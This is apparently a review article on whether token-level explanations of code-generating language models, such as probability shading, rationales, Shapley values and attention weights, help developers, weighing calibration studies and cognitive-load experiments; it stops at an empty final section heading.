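# Cognitive load and the level of detail in explanations of AI models: can developers use token-level explanations?

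## Tokens, levels of detail and mental effort

Large language models that write code, such as those behind GitHub Copilot, produce a program in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. Researchers have built explanations from numbers calculated for each token. Some colour the generated code by the probability the model gave each token. Others colour the programmer's request by how much each token in it contributed to the result. It is unclear whether programmers can use this much detail, or whether grouping the numbers by name, line or function would make them more useful.

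The short Python function below opens a file and returns its contents. The scores are invented for illustration, and the table leaves out the tokens for indentation and line breaks.

| Code | Score for each token | Score for the line |
|---|---|---|
| `def readFile(path):` | `def` 0.97, `read` 0.31, `File` 0.62, `(path` 0.55, `):` 0.90 | 0.67 |
| `with open(path) as f:` | `with` 0.72, `open` 0.98, `(path` 0.96, `)` 0.60, `as` 0.99, `f` 0.93, `:` 0.99 | 0.88 |
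| `return f.read()` | `return` 0.88, `f` 0.97, `.read` 0.94, `()` 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Whole function | | 0.83 |

Each token's score is the probability the model gave it when generating it (its generation probability). The scores for the lines and the function are plain averages of their tokens' scores.

A token-level display would shade each of the sixteen tokens, for example from white to red as the probability falls. The reddest would be `read`, but not because of an error. The model could just as well have called the function `loadFile` or `getFile`, so no single name got a high probability. The bracket after `path` is also fairly red, because the model might have gone on to specify a text encoding there. A programmer whose files contain accented letters would do well to check this. A line-by-line display would hide it, marking the first line as doubtful and giving the second a reassuring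 0.88. The overall score of 0.83 doesn't show where to look. With other numbers, the line score could have been the better guide, so this example doesn't establish which display is better. It does show a trade-off, since the token-level display includes the useful mark but the programmer has to tell it apart from a useless one. Can programmers do that, and how much effort does it take?

### Why tokens cut across names

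*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) loosely defines a token as a character, word or other string. A model generates code one token at a time, and each token's probability depends on the surrounding text, usually the text before it. A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Most tokenizers use some form of byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pairs that most often occur together in a large body of text. The resulting token boundaries are therefore based on frequency rather than the grammar of the programming language.

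A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, also starts by splitting code into tokens, but it follows fixed grammatical rules. As Li, Deng and Nie (2025) point out in *TokDrift*, a compiler always splits `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, whatever the spacing. A language model's tokenizer may not split it into those units, and the split may change with the spacing.

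Tokenizers split names the most, because programmers make them up freely and often run several words together. *On the Effect of Token Merging on Pre-trained Models for Code* (Saad, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that names account for around 70% of source code. It gives the example of `getUserDetails`, which a tokenizer may split into "get", "User" and "Details". On a set of C and C++ code samples, the models' tokenizers produced sequences about twice as long as those of a grammar-based tokenizer, so a token-level display of that code would have about twice as many marks as the code has grammatical parts.

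Models split names into parts because this greatly reduces the vocabulary they need and lets them put together names that never occurred in their training data, as *Big Code != Big Vocabulary* (2020) explains.

The tokens "read" and "File" at least mean something to a reader, but Li and colleagues describe a tokenizer that splits `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`. Adding a space after the dot changes the tokens to a dot and the whole word "factorial" without changing the program's meaning. In their example, this space changed the model's translation of the program from wrong to right. When they altered the tokens of other inputs in similar ways, also without changing the meaning, the most accurate of the nine models they tested switched between right and wrong answers on about 6% of them. Token boundaries therefore influence what a model does, and anyone who wants a faithful account of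 its behaviour cannot treat them as only a matter of display.

*TokEval* (Meister, 2026) measured how often token boundaries line up with the leaves of the abstract syntax tree, which represents the grammatical structure of a program. The leaves are the smallest grammatical parts, such as names, keywords and operators. For the tokenizer of Llama 3, a widely used open model, both ends of a leaf fell on token boundaries in only 51% of cases across fifteen programming languages. Some of the mismatches are probably harmless, because many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, which shifts a boundary by one character without cutting anything a reader would notice. A share near one half is also avoidable, since the tokenizers Meister measured ranged from 41% to 100%.

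### Granularity, amount, precision and scope

Granularity is the size of the unit that is given a score: a token, an expression, a line, a function or a whole output. It is easy to confuse with other properties of an explanation. This is a problem for experiments, because if two properties change at once, researchers cannot tell which one helped or hurt.

One such property is the amount shown. A tool that underlines only the three least likely tokens in a file is as fine-grained as possible, yet it gives developers far less to read than a coarser tool that displays a score for every line of a 2,000-line file. Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks*, show the same prompt twice with attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One version scores every token, and the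 other scores a few larger pieces, such as the description of the task and the requirement about upper and lower case. They find the token version hard to interpret because, they argue, developers do not reason one token at a time. That may be true, but the two versions differ in how many pieces they mark as well as in the size of those pieces. A version that marked only the five highest-scoring tokens would have made a fairer comparison.

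Numerical precision is separate from the size of the unit being scored. The score on `read` could appear as 0.31, as "low" or as a shade of red, and the unit would still be a single token. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that the 30 programmers in their study wanted highlights fine enough to narrow in on an error, but strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns a model's pattern over many outputs. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, argue for moving from tokens to larger categories and from local to global explanation, and their method, CodeQ, does both. But scope and level of detail are independent. *Protocode* (2025) describes an earlier method, ASTrust, that uses syntactic units at either scope. For one snippet,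 ASTrust draws the syntax tree with a score at every node, and for a large set of snippets, it reports the average score for each syntactic category. A token-level explanation can also be global, such as the average probability of the token `else` over ten thousand programs.

### Two kinds of developer

"Developer" covers two jobs here. Developers who write code with an assistant need to decide whether to accept, change or discard a completion, usually within seconds. Those who build, select or debug a model want to know why it fails on a certain kind of program, and can spend an afternoon finding out.

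Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) present two tools in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*. One measures how well a model predicts each type of syntactic element, and they ran it on twelve models and about ten million tokens. The other shows a model's uncertainty on the code's syntax tree, for people who use models to complete their programs.

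The distinction changes what counts as too much detail. The split into `.factor` and `ial` may be exactly what an engineer investigating a tokenizer is looking for, but it is clutter to a programmer who needs a factorial. Khati and colleagues describe a developer who wants to test whether a model consistently understands conditional logic. That is a reasonable goal, but it is mostly a model builder's, and showing that an explanation helps with it is weak evidence that the explanation would help a programmer who is looking at `readFile`.

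### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, largely regardless of how much information each item contains, and this second point matters most for code. Miller described an experimenter who taught himself to translate runs of binary digits into ordinary numbers in his head, and who could then repeat back about forty binary digits. He did this by packing the digits into larger groups, which Miller called chunks, and not by enlarging his memory. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and put the limit at about four chunks when people have no chance to rehearse or regroup the material.

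Programmers chunk code. Ben Shneiderman in 1976, and Katherine McKeithen and colleagues in 1981, asked people to memorise short programs, some in their proper order and some with the lines shuffled. Experienced programmers recalled far more of the proper programs than beginners did, but lost most or all of that advantage on the shuffled ones, because it came from recognising familiar structures. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on two ways of reading code that draw on this ability, and most programmers alternate between them. In bottom-up reading, a programmer groups pieces of syntax into larger ideas. In top-down reading, the programmer starts with a guess about what the program does and looks for telltale features, or "beacons", that support it.

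An experienced Python programmer probably takes in `with open(path) as f:` as one chunk, "open the file", while a beginner may need four or five. The token-level display shows both of them seven scores for that line. The size of the mismatch between tokens and chunks therefore depends on the reader, and no fixed unit, whether line or expression, will match everyone's chunks.

John Sweller developed cognitive load theory from the 1980s onwards, mainly to improve teaching. It separates intrinsic load, which comes from the number of things a person must consider together to do the task, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. Intrinsic load falls as a person learns the subject, while a designer can reduce extraneous load, for instance by putting a label on the diagram instead of in a paragraph beneath it. In the `readFile` example, the intrinsic load comes from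 deciding whether the missing encoding matters. Having to work out that the two shades on "read" and "File" belong to one name adds extraneous load, which merging the shades would remove.

Cowan's limit of four chunks applies to what a reader must keep in mind at once, so it does not show that sixteen coloured tokens are too many when the display stays on the screen. People read pages of several hundred words without trouble, and they can scan a shaded function for its darkest patch while ignoring the rest. Khati and colleagues assert that token-level explanations overwhelm developers. The theory makes this claim plausible, but only experiments can establish it.

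### How researchers measure load

The most common instrument is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) evaluated a tool for managing prompts and averaged the scales. Participants rated mental demand at nearly 30 out of 100, but the overall score was 21, in part because lower ratings on scales such as time pressure reduced the average. *Measuring Cognitive Load of Software Developers Based on Nasal Skin Temperature* (2022) used only four of the six scales, dropping physical demand and time pressure, so two studies that report NASA-TLX results may not have measured quite the same thing.

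A deeper problem with questionnaires is that people may not know how hard they have worked. White and colleagues had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, with or without a chatbot, and then answer questions about the code. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated, and the student pressed a button. People press more slowly when the main task occupies them more. With the chatbot, response times rose by 11.2%, but scores on the NASA-TLX questionnaire did not change significantly. Comprehension was almost the same, at 3.22 correct answers out of four with the chatbot and 3.23 without.

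The sample is small and consists of students, and a chat window on a second screen is very different from coloured tokens. The students also filled in the questionnaire after the quiz, which they all took without the chatbot, so their ratings may partly describe the quiz. Even so, a gap like this is a reason to be careful with any study of explanations that relies on ratings alone.

Response time measures total load, so it cannot separate the effort of reading a confusing display from hard, useful thinking about the code. Researchers also disagree about whether it is practical. *RTMS* (2026), which describes a system that supports students while they debug, rejects methods with a second task as impractical for programming. It prefers eye tracking, which follows a reader from moment to moment and shows load in the width of the pupil, the length of each fixation and the jumps between fixations.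 White and colleagues object to the cost of physiological equipment, its delicate calibration and its sensitivity to noise. Coloured code adds another difficulty because pupils respond to light as well as to effort, so a shaded display and a plain one can produce different pupil sizes even when the reader's effort is the same. Long fixations are also ambiguous, since people look longer both at what puzzles them and at what interests them.

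Many studies only time the task. A short time can mean that the display was clearer or that the reader stopped checking, so a study also needs to measure correctness to tell which. In the study by White and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the students read the chatbot's explanation instead of the code, and one of them reported missing vital information as a result. The nasal-temperature experiment at least tied speed to a correct result by recording how long each person took from seeing the specification to passing the tests.

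## How token-level explanations are computed

There are two kinds of token-level explanation. Uncertainty scores, like the probabilities in the `readFile` example, measure how probable each generated token was under the model. Attributions identify which input tokens led to the output. The two need different calculations and mislead in different ways.

### Uncertainty scores

Before writing each token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Esmaeili (2026), in *TokenScope*, presents a tool that displays several numbers calculated from these probabilities. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, and $y_t$ for the token the model actually writes. Four of the numbers are:

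- generation probability: $p_t(y_t)$
- surprisal: $-\log p_t(y_t)$
- entropy: $H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$
- margin: the highest probability at step $t$ minus the second highest

Surprisal ranks tokens in the same order as generation probability, so switching between them changes the shades in a display but not which token is darkest. Entropy and margin also depend on the probabilities of tokens the model did not write. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more candidates. Margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. If two names each have a probability of 0.49, the margin is zero, but the entropy is moderate, at about 1.1 bits, because there are only two likely candidates.

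Here is an invented example. A programmer asks for Python code that pauses for a given number of hours. The model writes `delay = hours * 60` and passes `delay` to Python's sleep function, which counts in seconds, so the constant should have been 3600. Suppose that the tokenizer keeps these names and numbers whole. With logarithms to base 2, the scores might be:

| Token written | Probability | Other candidates | Surprisal | Entropy | Margin |
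|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `delay` | 0.22 | `seconds` 0.20, `wait` 0.18, `timeout` 0.15, `duration` 0.15, `total` 0.10 | 2.18 | 2.54 | 0.02 |
| `60` | 0.94 | `3600` 0.05, `24` 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

All four measures flag `delay`, which is a good name, and miss `60`, which is the bug. Choosing a different formula doesn't help, because every formula starts from the same probabilities of what text comes next. Those probabilities can be low for a correct name when many other names would also work, and high for a wrong value when the mistake is common.

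Equally good alternatives are fairly common in practice. In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in real Python projects. About half of the completions that passed the projects' tests differed from the original line.

Splitting a name into tokens distorts the scores further. In `readFile`, the token `read` had a probability of 0.31 and `File` had 0.62. The probability of the whole name is the product, 0.19, which is lower than either. A token-level display makes `File` look twice as likely to be right as `read`, although a programmer can only accept or reject the whole name. Later parts of a name often score high just because the first part has narrowed the choice.

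Missing code is harder still to show, since there is no token to colour. The missing text encoding in `readFile` showed up only as a score of 0.60 on the closing bracket. If the bracket had scored 0.99, the scores would not have revealed the omission. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had the same difficulty labelling errors in generated programs. Where a repair inserted code, they counted the token right after the gap as wrong. So even a display that matched these labels perfectly would sometimes mark a correct token because code was missing before it.

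### Calibration of code models

An uncertainty score could still be useful if it were well calibrated. If completions with a score of 0.9 were correct nine times in ten, programmers could decide how carefully to check each one.

Spiess and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, Codex (an earlier OpenAI code model) and CodeGen2, on writing functions, completing lines and repairing bugs. They found such models well calibrated at predicting the next token of existing code, which is what training optimises, but token probabilities were a less reliable guide to whether generated code passed tests. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed. Spiess and colleagues measured confidence as both the average and the product of the token probabilities. With either measure, the average gap between confidence and actual success was large in most cases, ranging from 0.09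 to 0.73 across models and tasks.

A standard remedy is Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve from raw scores to observed success. Across all the confidence measures tested, including some where the model rated its own answer, it cut the average gap from 0.32 to 0.03, but this figure overstates the benefit. If a score carries no information, the fit pushes every prediction towards the overall success rate, which nearly eliminates the gap but gives every completion almost the same number.

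The Brier skill score compares predicted probabilities with a baseline that always predicts the overall success rate. Let $B$ be the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), and let $B_{ref}$ be the same quantity for the baseline. The skill score is $(B_{ref}-B)/B_{ref}$. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the baseline, and negative for worse ones. For GPT-3.5's line completions, the average token probability had a skill of −0.87 before scaling and 0.08 after it. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, so the scaled probability has some predictive value, though not much. The scaling also transferred poorly between tasks. When they fitted it to line completion and applied it to writing functions, average skill fell from 0.12 to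 −1.28.

Those results concern whole lines and functions, whereas Gros and Devanbu measured calibration for individual tokens. They had GPT-4o and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder each attempt 1,775 programming problems, then asked stronger models to repair the failing programs with as few changes as possible. They counted tokens that the repair left unchanged as correct. After Platt scaling, the skill of the models' token probabilities was 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.00 for Qwen. In pairs of one kept token and one changed token, the kept token had the higher probability 61% of the time for GPT-4o and 52% for Qwen, where guessing would give 50%.

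Scoring whole lines by their least likely token barely helped, at 61% and 55%. Grouping tokens into larger units, as proposed, may make a display easier to read, but at least here it did little to improve error detection based on token probabilities.

Gros and Devanbu had more success with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal representations of the code. The probes predicted which tokens a repair would change. This is close to an edit probability, but the repairs came mostly from other models rather than programmers. For GPT-4o's code, the probes' skill after scaling was 0.14 to 0.17 at the token level. But when the probes' training data left out tasks from real GitHub projects, skill on those tasks' tokens was at most 0.03. This is discouraging because a programmer's own project is also likely to be missing from the training data.

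There is also no settled way to combine token probabilities into a single score. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes using the lowest token probability, or the average of the few lowest, on the hypothesis that a revision's correctness depends on a few local edits. In the `readFile` example, taking the minimum would lower the second line's score from 0.88 to 0.60, which would restore the warning about the encoding. It would also lower the first line's score to 0.31 because a harmless name has a low probability.

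The probabilities of a program's least likely tokens don't reliably show whether it will fail. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) averaged the probabilities of the least likely 10% of tokens in each program from four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On MBPP+, a set of introductory Python tasks, OpenCoder's average was 0.550 in programs that passed and 0.542 in those that failed. On BigCodeBench, which has harder tasks that call many software libraries, failing programs had a higher average than passing ones for two of the models. CodeLlama's average was 0.602 in passing programs and 0.730 in failing ones.

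They also tried 17 uncertainty measures on MBPP+ and another set of short tasks. Given a failing program and a passing one, no measure ranked the failing one as riskier more than 70% of the time. Still, keeping only the tenth of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs with the highest average probability raised the pass rate from 46% to 66%. On BigCodeBench, the same filter left no passing programs.

Rathnasuriya and Yang compared whole programs, so their results don't show whether the low-scoring tokens in a failing program were near the bug. The models they tested are also small and about two years old or more. Stronger models may be better calibrated, but instruction tuning (extra training that teaches a model to follow requests) made two of the tested models more confident in their failing programs.

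### Greedy rationalization

The simplest form of attribution to describe is a rationale: a small set of input tokens that is enough, on its own, to produce the same prediction. Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, define the best rationale for a token $y_t$ as the smallest set $S$ of earlier tokens for which $y_t$ is still the model's most likely next token:

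$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_v \, p(v \mid y_S) = y_t$$

Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they build one up greedily:

1. Start with no context.
2. Try adding each remaining token, and keep the one that most raises the probability of $y_t$.
3. Stop when $y_t$ is the model's most likely prediction. Otherwise, repeat step 2.

In their illustration, the model has to predict "bark" and the rationale so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, while "hungry" gives 0.13, "The" gives 0.04 and "and" gives 0.03. The algorithm therefore adds "loud" and checks whether "bark" is now the most likely word.

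The procedure feeds the model fragments of text, which ordinary training does not prepare it for. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was given only the word "the" from somewhere after the first position, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues fixed this by fine-tuning the model on text with words removed at random. Its performance on complete text did not get worse, but the resulting rationale describes the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different tokens from the original.

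The researchers compared greedy rationales with methods that rank tokens by attention or by gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each token's representation. GPT-2 had to complete analogies, such as naming a country's capital, after reading an irrelevant sentence. Greedy rationales averaged 7.1 tokens, against 14.5 to 38 for the other methods. On the 40 examples where the researchers could search exhaustively, greedy rationales were about 1.2 times the shortest possible length. Only 43% of greedy rationales avoided the irrelevant sentence entirely, though this was far better than the next best method's 13%. The rest included at least one word from that sentence, even though the model made the same prediction without it.

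One of their other results is less favourable to using greedy rationales in a display that highlights just a few tokens. They asked people which words in 107 story passages were needed to guess the last word. Complete greedy rationales matched the human choices best, largely because the method stopped adding tokens at a better point. When only the first five tokens from each method were compared, those chosen by averaging all the model's attention weights matched the human choices better.

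Rationales can also omit tokens that would have worked as well as the ones they keep. If `path` appears twice in a prompt, either occurrence may be enough, but the greedy method will usually keep only one, and a reader could easily conclude that the other played no part. When a name is split into several tokens, the method may keep only one of them, such as `User` from `getUserDetails`. A rationale does not show whether the prediction is right. The rationale for the `60` in the sleep example might be `hours` and `*`, which would suggest that the model followed a familiar conversion to minutes, but the programmer would still have to notice that the code needs seconds.

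### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. For a prompt, the tokens are the players, and the winnings are some measure of how well the model's response survives when only part of the prompt remains. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in a random order. A token's Shapley value is the average change it makes when its turn comes, taken over all possible orders. For $n$ tokens in a set $N$, with $v(S)$ as the result of keeping only the tokens in $S$, it is:

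$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

In an invented prompt, only two tokens matter, "sort" and "descending". The result is 0 with neither, 0.6 with "sort" alone, 0.5 with "descending" alone (because it hints at sorting) and 1 with both. "Sort" adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.45 for "descending". The values always add up to the total effect, so they are easy to display as shares.

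Unlike a greedy rationale, this method splits credit between alternatives, so two interchangeable occurrences of `path` each get half the credit. This is fairer, but it can make important information look minor when the prompt repeats it often. Dividing a name into several tokens spreads out its score in a similar way.

An exact calculation needs a result for every subset of the prompt's tokens. A prompt of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets, which is about a million for 20 tokens and over a billion for 30, so practical methods use a sample. Khati and colleagues estimate that KernelSHAP, a common approximation, needs roughly $2p + 2{,}048$ runs of the model for $p$ tokens, or 3,048 runs for a 500-token prompt. They chose greedy rationalization for CodeQ partly because they considered KernelSHAP to require too much computation. Building a seven-token rationale from 500 candidates with greedy rationalization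 takes more runs (3,479), but these are much shorter because each contains only the tokens chosen so far and one candidate.

TokenSHAP, which Vitale and colleagues describe, estimates Shapley values for a whole response at once. It deletes random sets of tokens from the prompt, collects a new response each time, and compares that response with the original by the words they share, giving rarer words more weight. This comparison is weak for code because the number of changed words doesn't show whether the behaviour changed. Renaming a variable throughout a function changes many words without affecting what the code does, whereas changing `3600` to `60` breaks the program even though only one word is different.

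This type of attribution can provide a hint that the model omitted something. Vitale and colleagues point out that if a requirement in the prompt gets a score near zero, the model may have ignored it or may still have produced the right code. A developer has to read the code to find out which. A greedy rationale cannot provide this hint directly, because it starts from a token that the model did write.

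### Attention weights

Attention weights are the attributions that need the least extra computation, because the model has already computed them. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer updates its representation of a token by mixing in information from earlier tokens, in proportions set by the attention weights. A tool can colour earlier tokens by the weight they received when the model was writing a given token. It can also show a token's "attention mass", the average attention that the token receives from everything written after it, as Esmaeili's tool does.

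A model has many layers, with several sets of weights (called heads) in each, so a tool has to pick one or average them. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that very different weights often left a prediction almost unchanged, and argued that attention is not explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that this does not rule attention out, since a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. Vafa and colleagues reviewed this literature and concluded that explanations based on attention are generally not faithful but may be plausible, meaning that people can make sense of them. They also cite the problem that, by the later layers, each position already contains information from other tokens, so a high weight on `path` need not mean that the model was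 using the word "path".

Their own experiments fit this conclusion fairly well. When they averaged GPT-2's attention over all layers and added tokens in that order until the prediction was right, 98% of the rationales in the analogy test included words from the irrelevant sentence. In a translation test, though, the most attended word was as good a guide as the first word chosen by any other method. Attention may therefore be reasonable for finding one or two relevant tokens, but poor for identifying everything the prediction depended on.

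Code explanations that are plausible but not faithful are a risk. A programmer who sees the expected words highlighted may trust the output more, even though the highlighting doesn't show what determined it.

### Access to token probabilities

These methods need different kinds of access to the model. TokenSHAP needs only the text of the responses, while uncertainty scores need token probabilities. Greedy rationalization needs token probabilities too, along with the model's predictions on partial prompts and usually fine-tuning. Attention requires the model's internals. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can get all of these. Users of the leading commercial models often cannot, and their access had narrowed by late 2026.

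OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer this setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two strongest models in the guide, do not.

In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced that log probabilities were available for Gemini on Google's cloud service in July 2025. A user later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had begun to reject requests for them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug and was told that the change was intended and the version 3 models no longer return these values.

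In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for calling its Claude models through OpenAI's software library listed the log-probability setting as ignored. In the 2026 version, Anthropic warns that most unsupported settings are "silently ignored", so a program that requests log probabilities may get a normal answer without them and no error.

Even when developers can access token probabilities, these may mean something different for a model that reasons before it answers. If the name `delay` already appears in the model's reasoning, its probability in the final code may be close to 1, even though five other names would have worked as well. The calibration results from older models might therefore not apply to these models.

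Losing access to a model's internals may matter less for finding errors than it seems. Gros and Devanbu's smallest probe used a separate model with 0.5 billion parameters to read code that GPT-4o had written, so it didn't need access to GPT-4o's internals. They also asked GPT-4o for several answers to the same problem and gave more confidence to the tokens that recurred. After scaling, token-level skill was 0.14 for the probe, 0.13 for the repeated answers and 0.02 for GPT-4o's own probabilities.

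## What happens when people are shown more detail

Most experiments on the level of detail in explanations have used tasks unrelated to code. People priced apartments, chose meals for imaginary aliens or listened to recommended songs, with varying amounts of information about how a model reached its answer. These studies apply to programmers only by analogy, but one of them is the evidence cited for the claim that token-level explanations overload developers.

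### Predicting apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway, and essentially the same predicted prices. Only the presentation of the model differed. For some participants it used two of the facts (floor area and the number of bathrooms), and for others all eight. Some saw the formula behind the prediction, and others saw only the prediction. The two-feature formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

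In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate. Those who saw a two-feature model with its formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On average, participants would have done better by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions.

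The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, which made the model's predictions much too high. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the bathrooms added over a million dollars to the predicted price. People who could see the model's formula, which showed where the mistake came from, corrected the price less than people who couldn't.

The later experiments tried to find out why:

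| Experiment | People | What was new | Did people correct the model's mistakes less when they saw the formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes, on the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

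Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula overloaded people with information, so they failed to notice the odd combination of rooms. The third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. People who had already thought about each apartment, or who read a warning that its layout was unusual, were less likely to miss the problem.

The researchers inferred the overload from people's estimates and did not measure it, so other explanations are possible. People may trust a model more when they can see how it works, and a warning would make them more sceptical whether or not they were overloaded. The researchers raised this possibility before the first experiment. They also suspected that people's estimates stayed close to their own earlier guesses of what the model would say. The effect remained when the fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, so those guesses can't be the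 whole explanation.

The overload explanation fits even less well with the results on the number of features. If too many numbers were to blame, people should have missed the mistakes much more often with an eight-feature formula than with a two-feature one. The researchers saw no strong effect of this kind, so they used only the two-feature model in the fourth experiment. In the first two experiments, however, people who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating the prices of ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned to test for this pattern, but it appeared in both experiments.

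### The citation behind the overload claim

Khati and colleagues write that token-level explanations "overwhelm developers with fine-grained detail, leading to cognitive overload", which makes it nearly impossible to learn anything useful from them. They cite only the apartment experiments for this claim.

The participants in those experiments were laypeople, and none of them saw tokens or lines of code. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that data scientists or experts in a subject might behave differently. The experiments varied the amount of information and whether people could see the formula, but not the granularity of that information. The number of bathrooms, for example, was a single feature in both the two-feature and the eight-feature formulas.

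The formula was also the same for every apartment, which makes it closer to the global explanations that Khati and colleagues recommend than to a set of scores for one piece of code. It did harm even with only two features. If two numbers are enough to overload people, merging the sixteen scores for `readFile` into three line scores would not solve the problem. Merging them might not help either if the cause was something else, such as misplaced trust. Taken at face value, the result is a reason not to show explanations by default, whatever their level of detail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and suggest hiding a model's workings until someone asks for them.

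Grouping does not guarantee a small display. CodeQ produces a table of how strongly each category of code influences every other category. Khati and colleagues show only a ten-by-ten part of it because the full table could overwhelm readers.

Some of the lessons probably carry over to programming. People who saw the simple formula understood the model best but caught fewer of its mistakes. So an explanation that helps developers predict what a code model will do may not help them find more bugs. An explanation can also distract people from the thing it explains, as the chatbot's explanations seem to have done for some students in the experiment by White and colleagues.

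Both remedies are worth trying with programmers. A tool could ask programmers what they expect a function to do, or which cases it must handle, before it shows any scores. The warning is much harder to copy, because the researchers knew in advance which apartments were unusual. A programming tool would have to find the unusual cases itself, and token probabilities have not been good at finding errors.

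### Length, new concepts and repetition

Properties other than the amount of information may also make an explanation hard to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied several properties separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Their explanations were lists of rules about what an alien wants to eat, such as "rainy and grumpy → dairy or vegetables". A second version with the same structure was about medicines for aliens. They chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

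Participants had to work out what the model would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed. The researchers ran six experiments, testing each of three properties separately in both settings. They recruited 900 people but kept only 367, excluding most of the others because they failed the practice questions.

Each extra line of rules added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra "cognitive chunk" added about six. Lage and colleagues use this term for a combination of conditions that can recur in the rules, such as "rainy and grumpy". Repeating single conditions on more lines had no significant effect. The effect of length was also less certain than that of chunks, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. (The text and the table of results disagree about which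 one.)

The most surprising result was that giving names to combinations slowed people down. In half of the chunk questions, the rules spelled out each combination wherever it occurred. In the other half, the explanation defined a name for it at the top and then used the name, much as a programmer defines a variable. People were about 8 seconds slower with names in the food experiment and 13 seconds slower in the medical one, although the researchers had expected names to save time. The definitions added only one to five lines, which accounts for at most a few seconds of the difference. People may have lost time looking back and forth between the names and their definitions.

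Grouping tokens could add effort for programmers as well as save it. Combining `read` and `File` into `readFile` could save effort because programmers already use that unit. Grouping them under a category such as "structural", which is one of CodeQ's, could add effort because programmers have to learn what the category includes, even if it reduces the number of marks by the same amount.

New concepts probably take less effort to use with practice. Miller's experimenter had to train himself before he could group binary digits. In the alien experiments, each question was about a different alien, so participants had little reason to learn anything from one question to the next. A developer who saw the same ten categories every day might soon stop looking them up.

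None of these properties had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over harder explanations. People in a hurry may make more mistakes instead. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues had 1,000 people work out the predictions of simple models by hand, and how those predictions would change with the input. Accuracy fell as the number of operations needed to run the model increased.

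### Simpler charts and what they leave out

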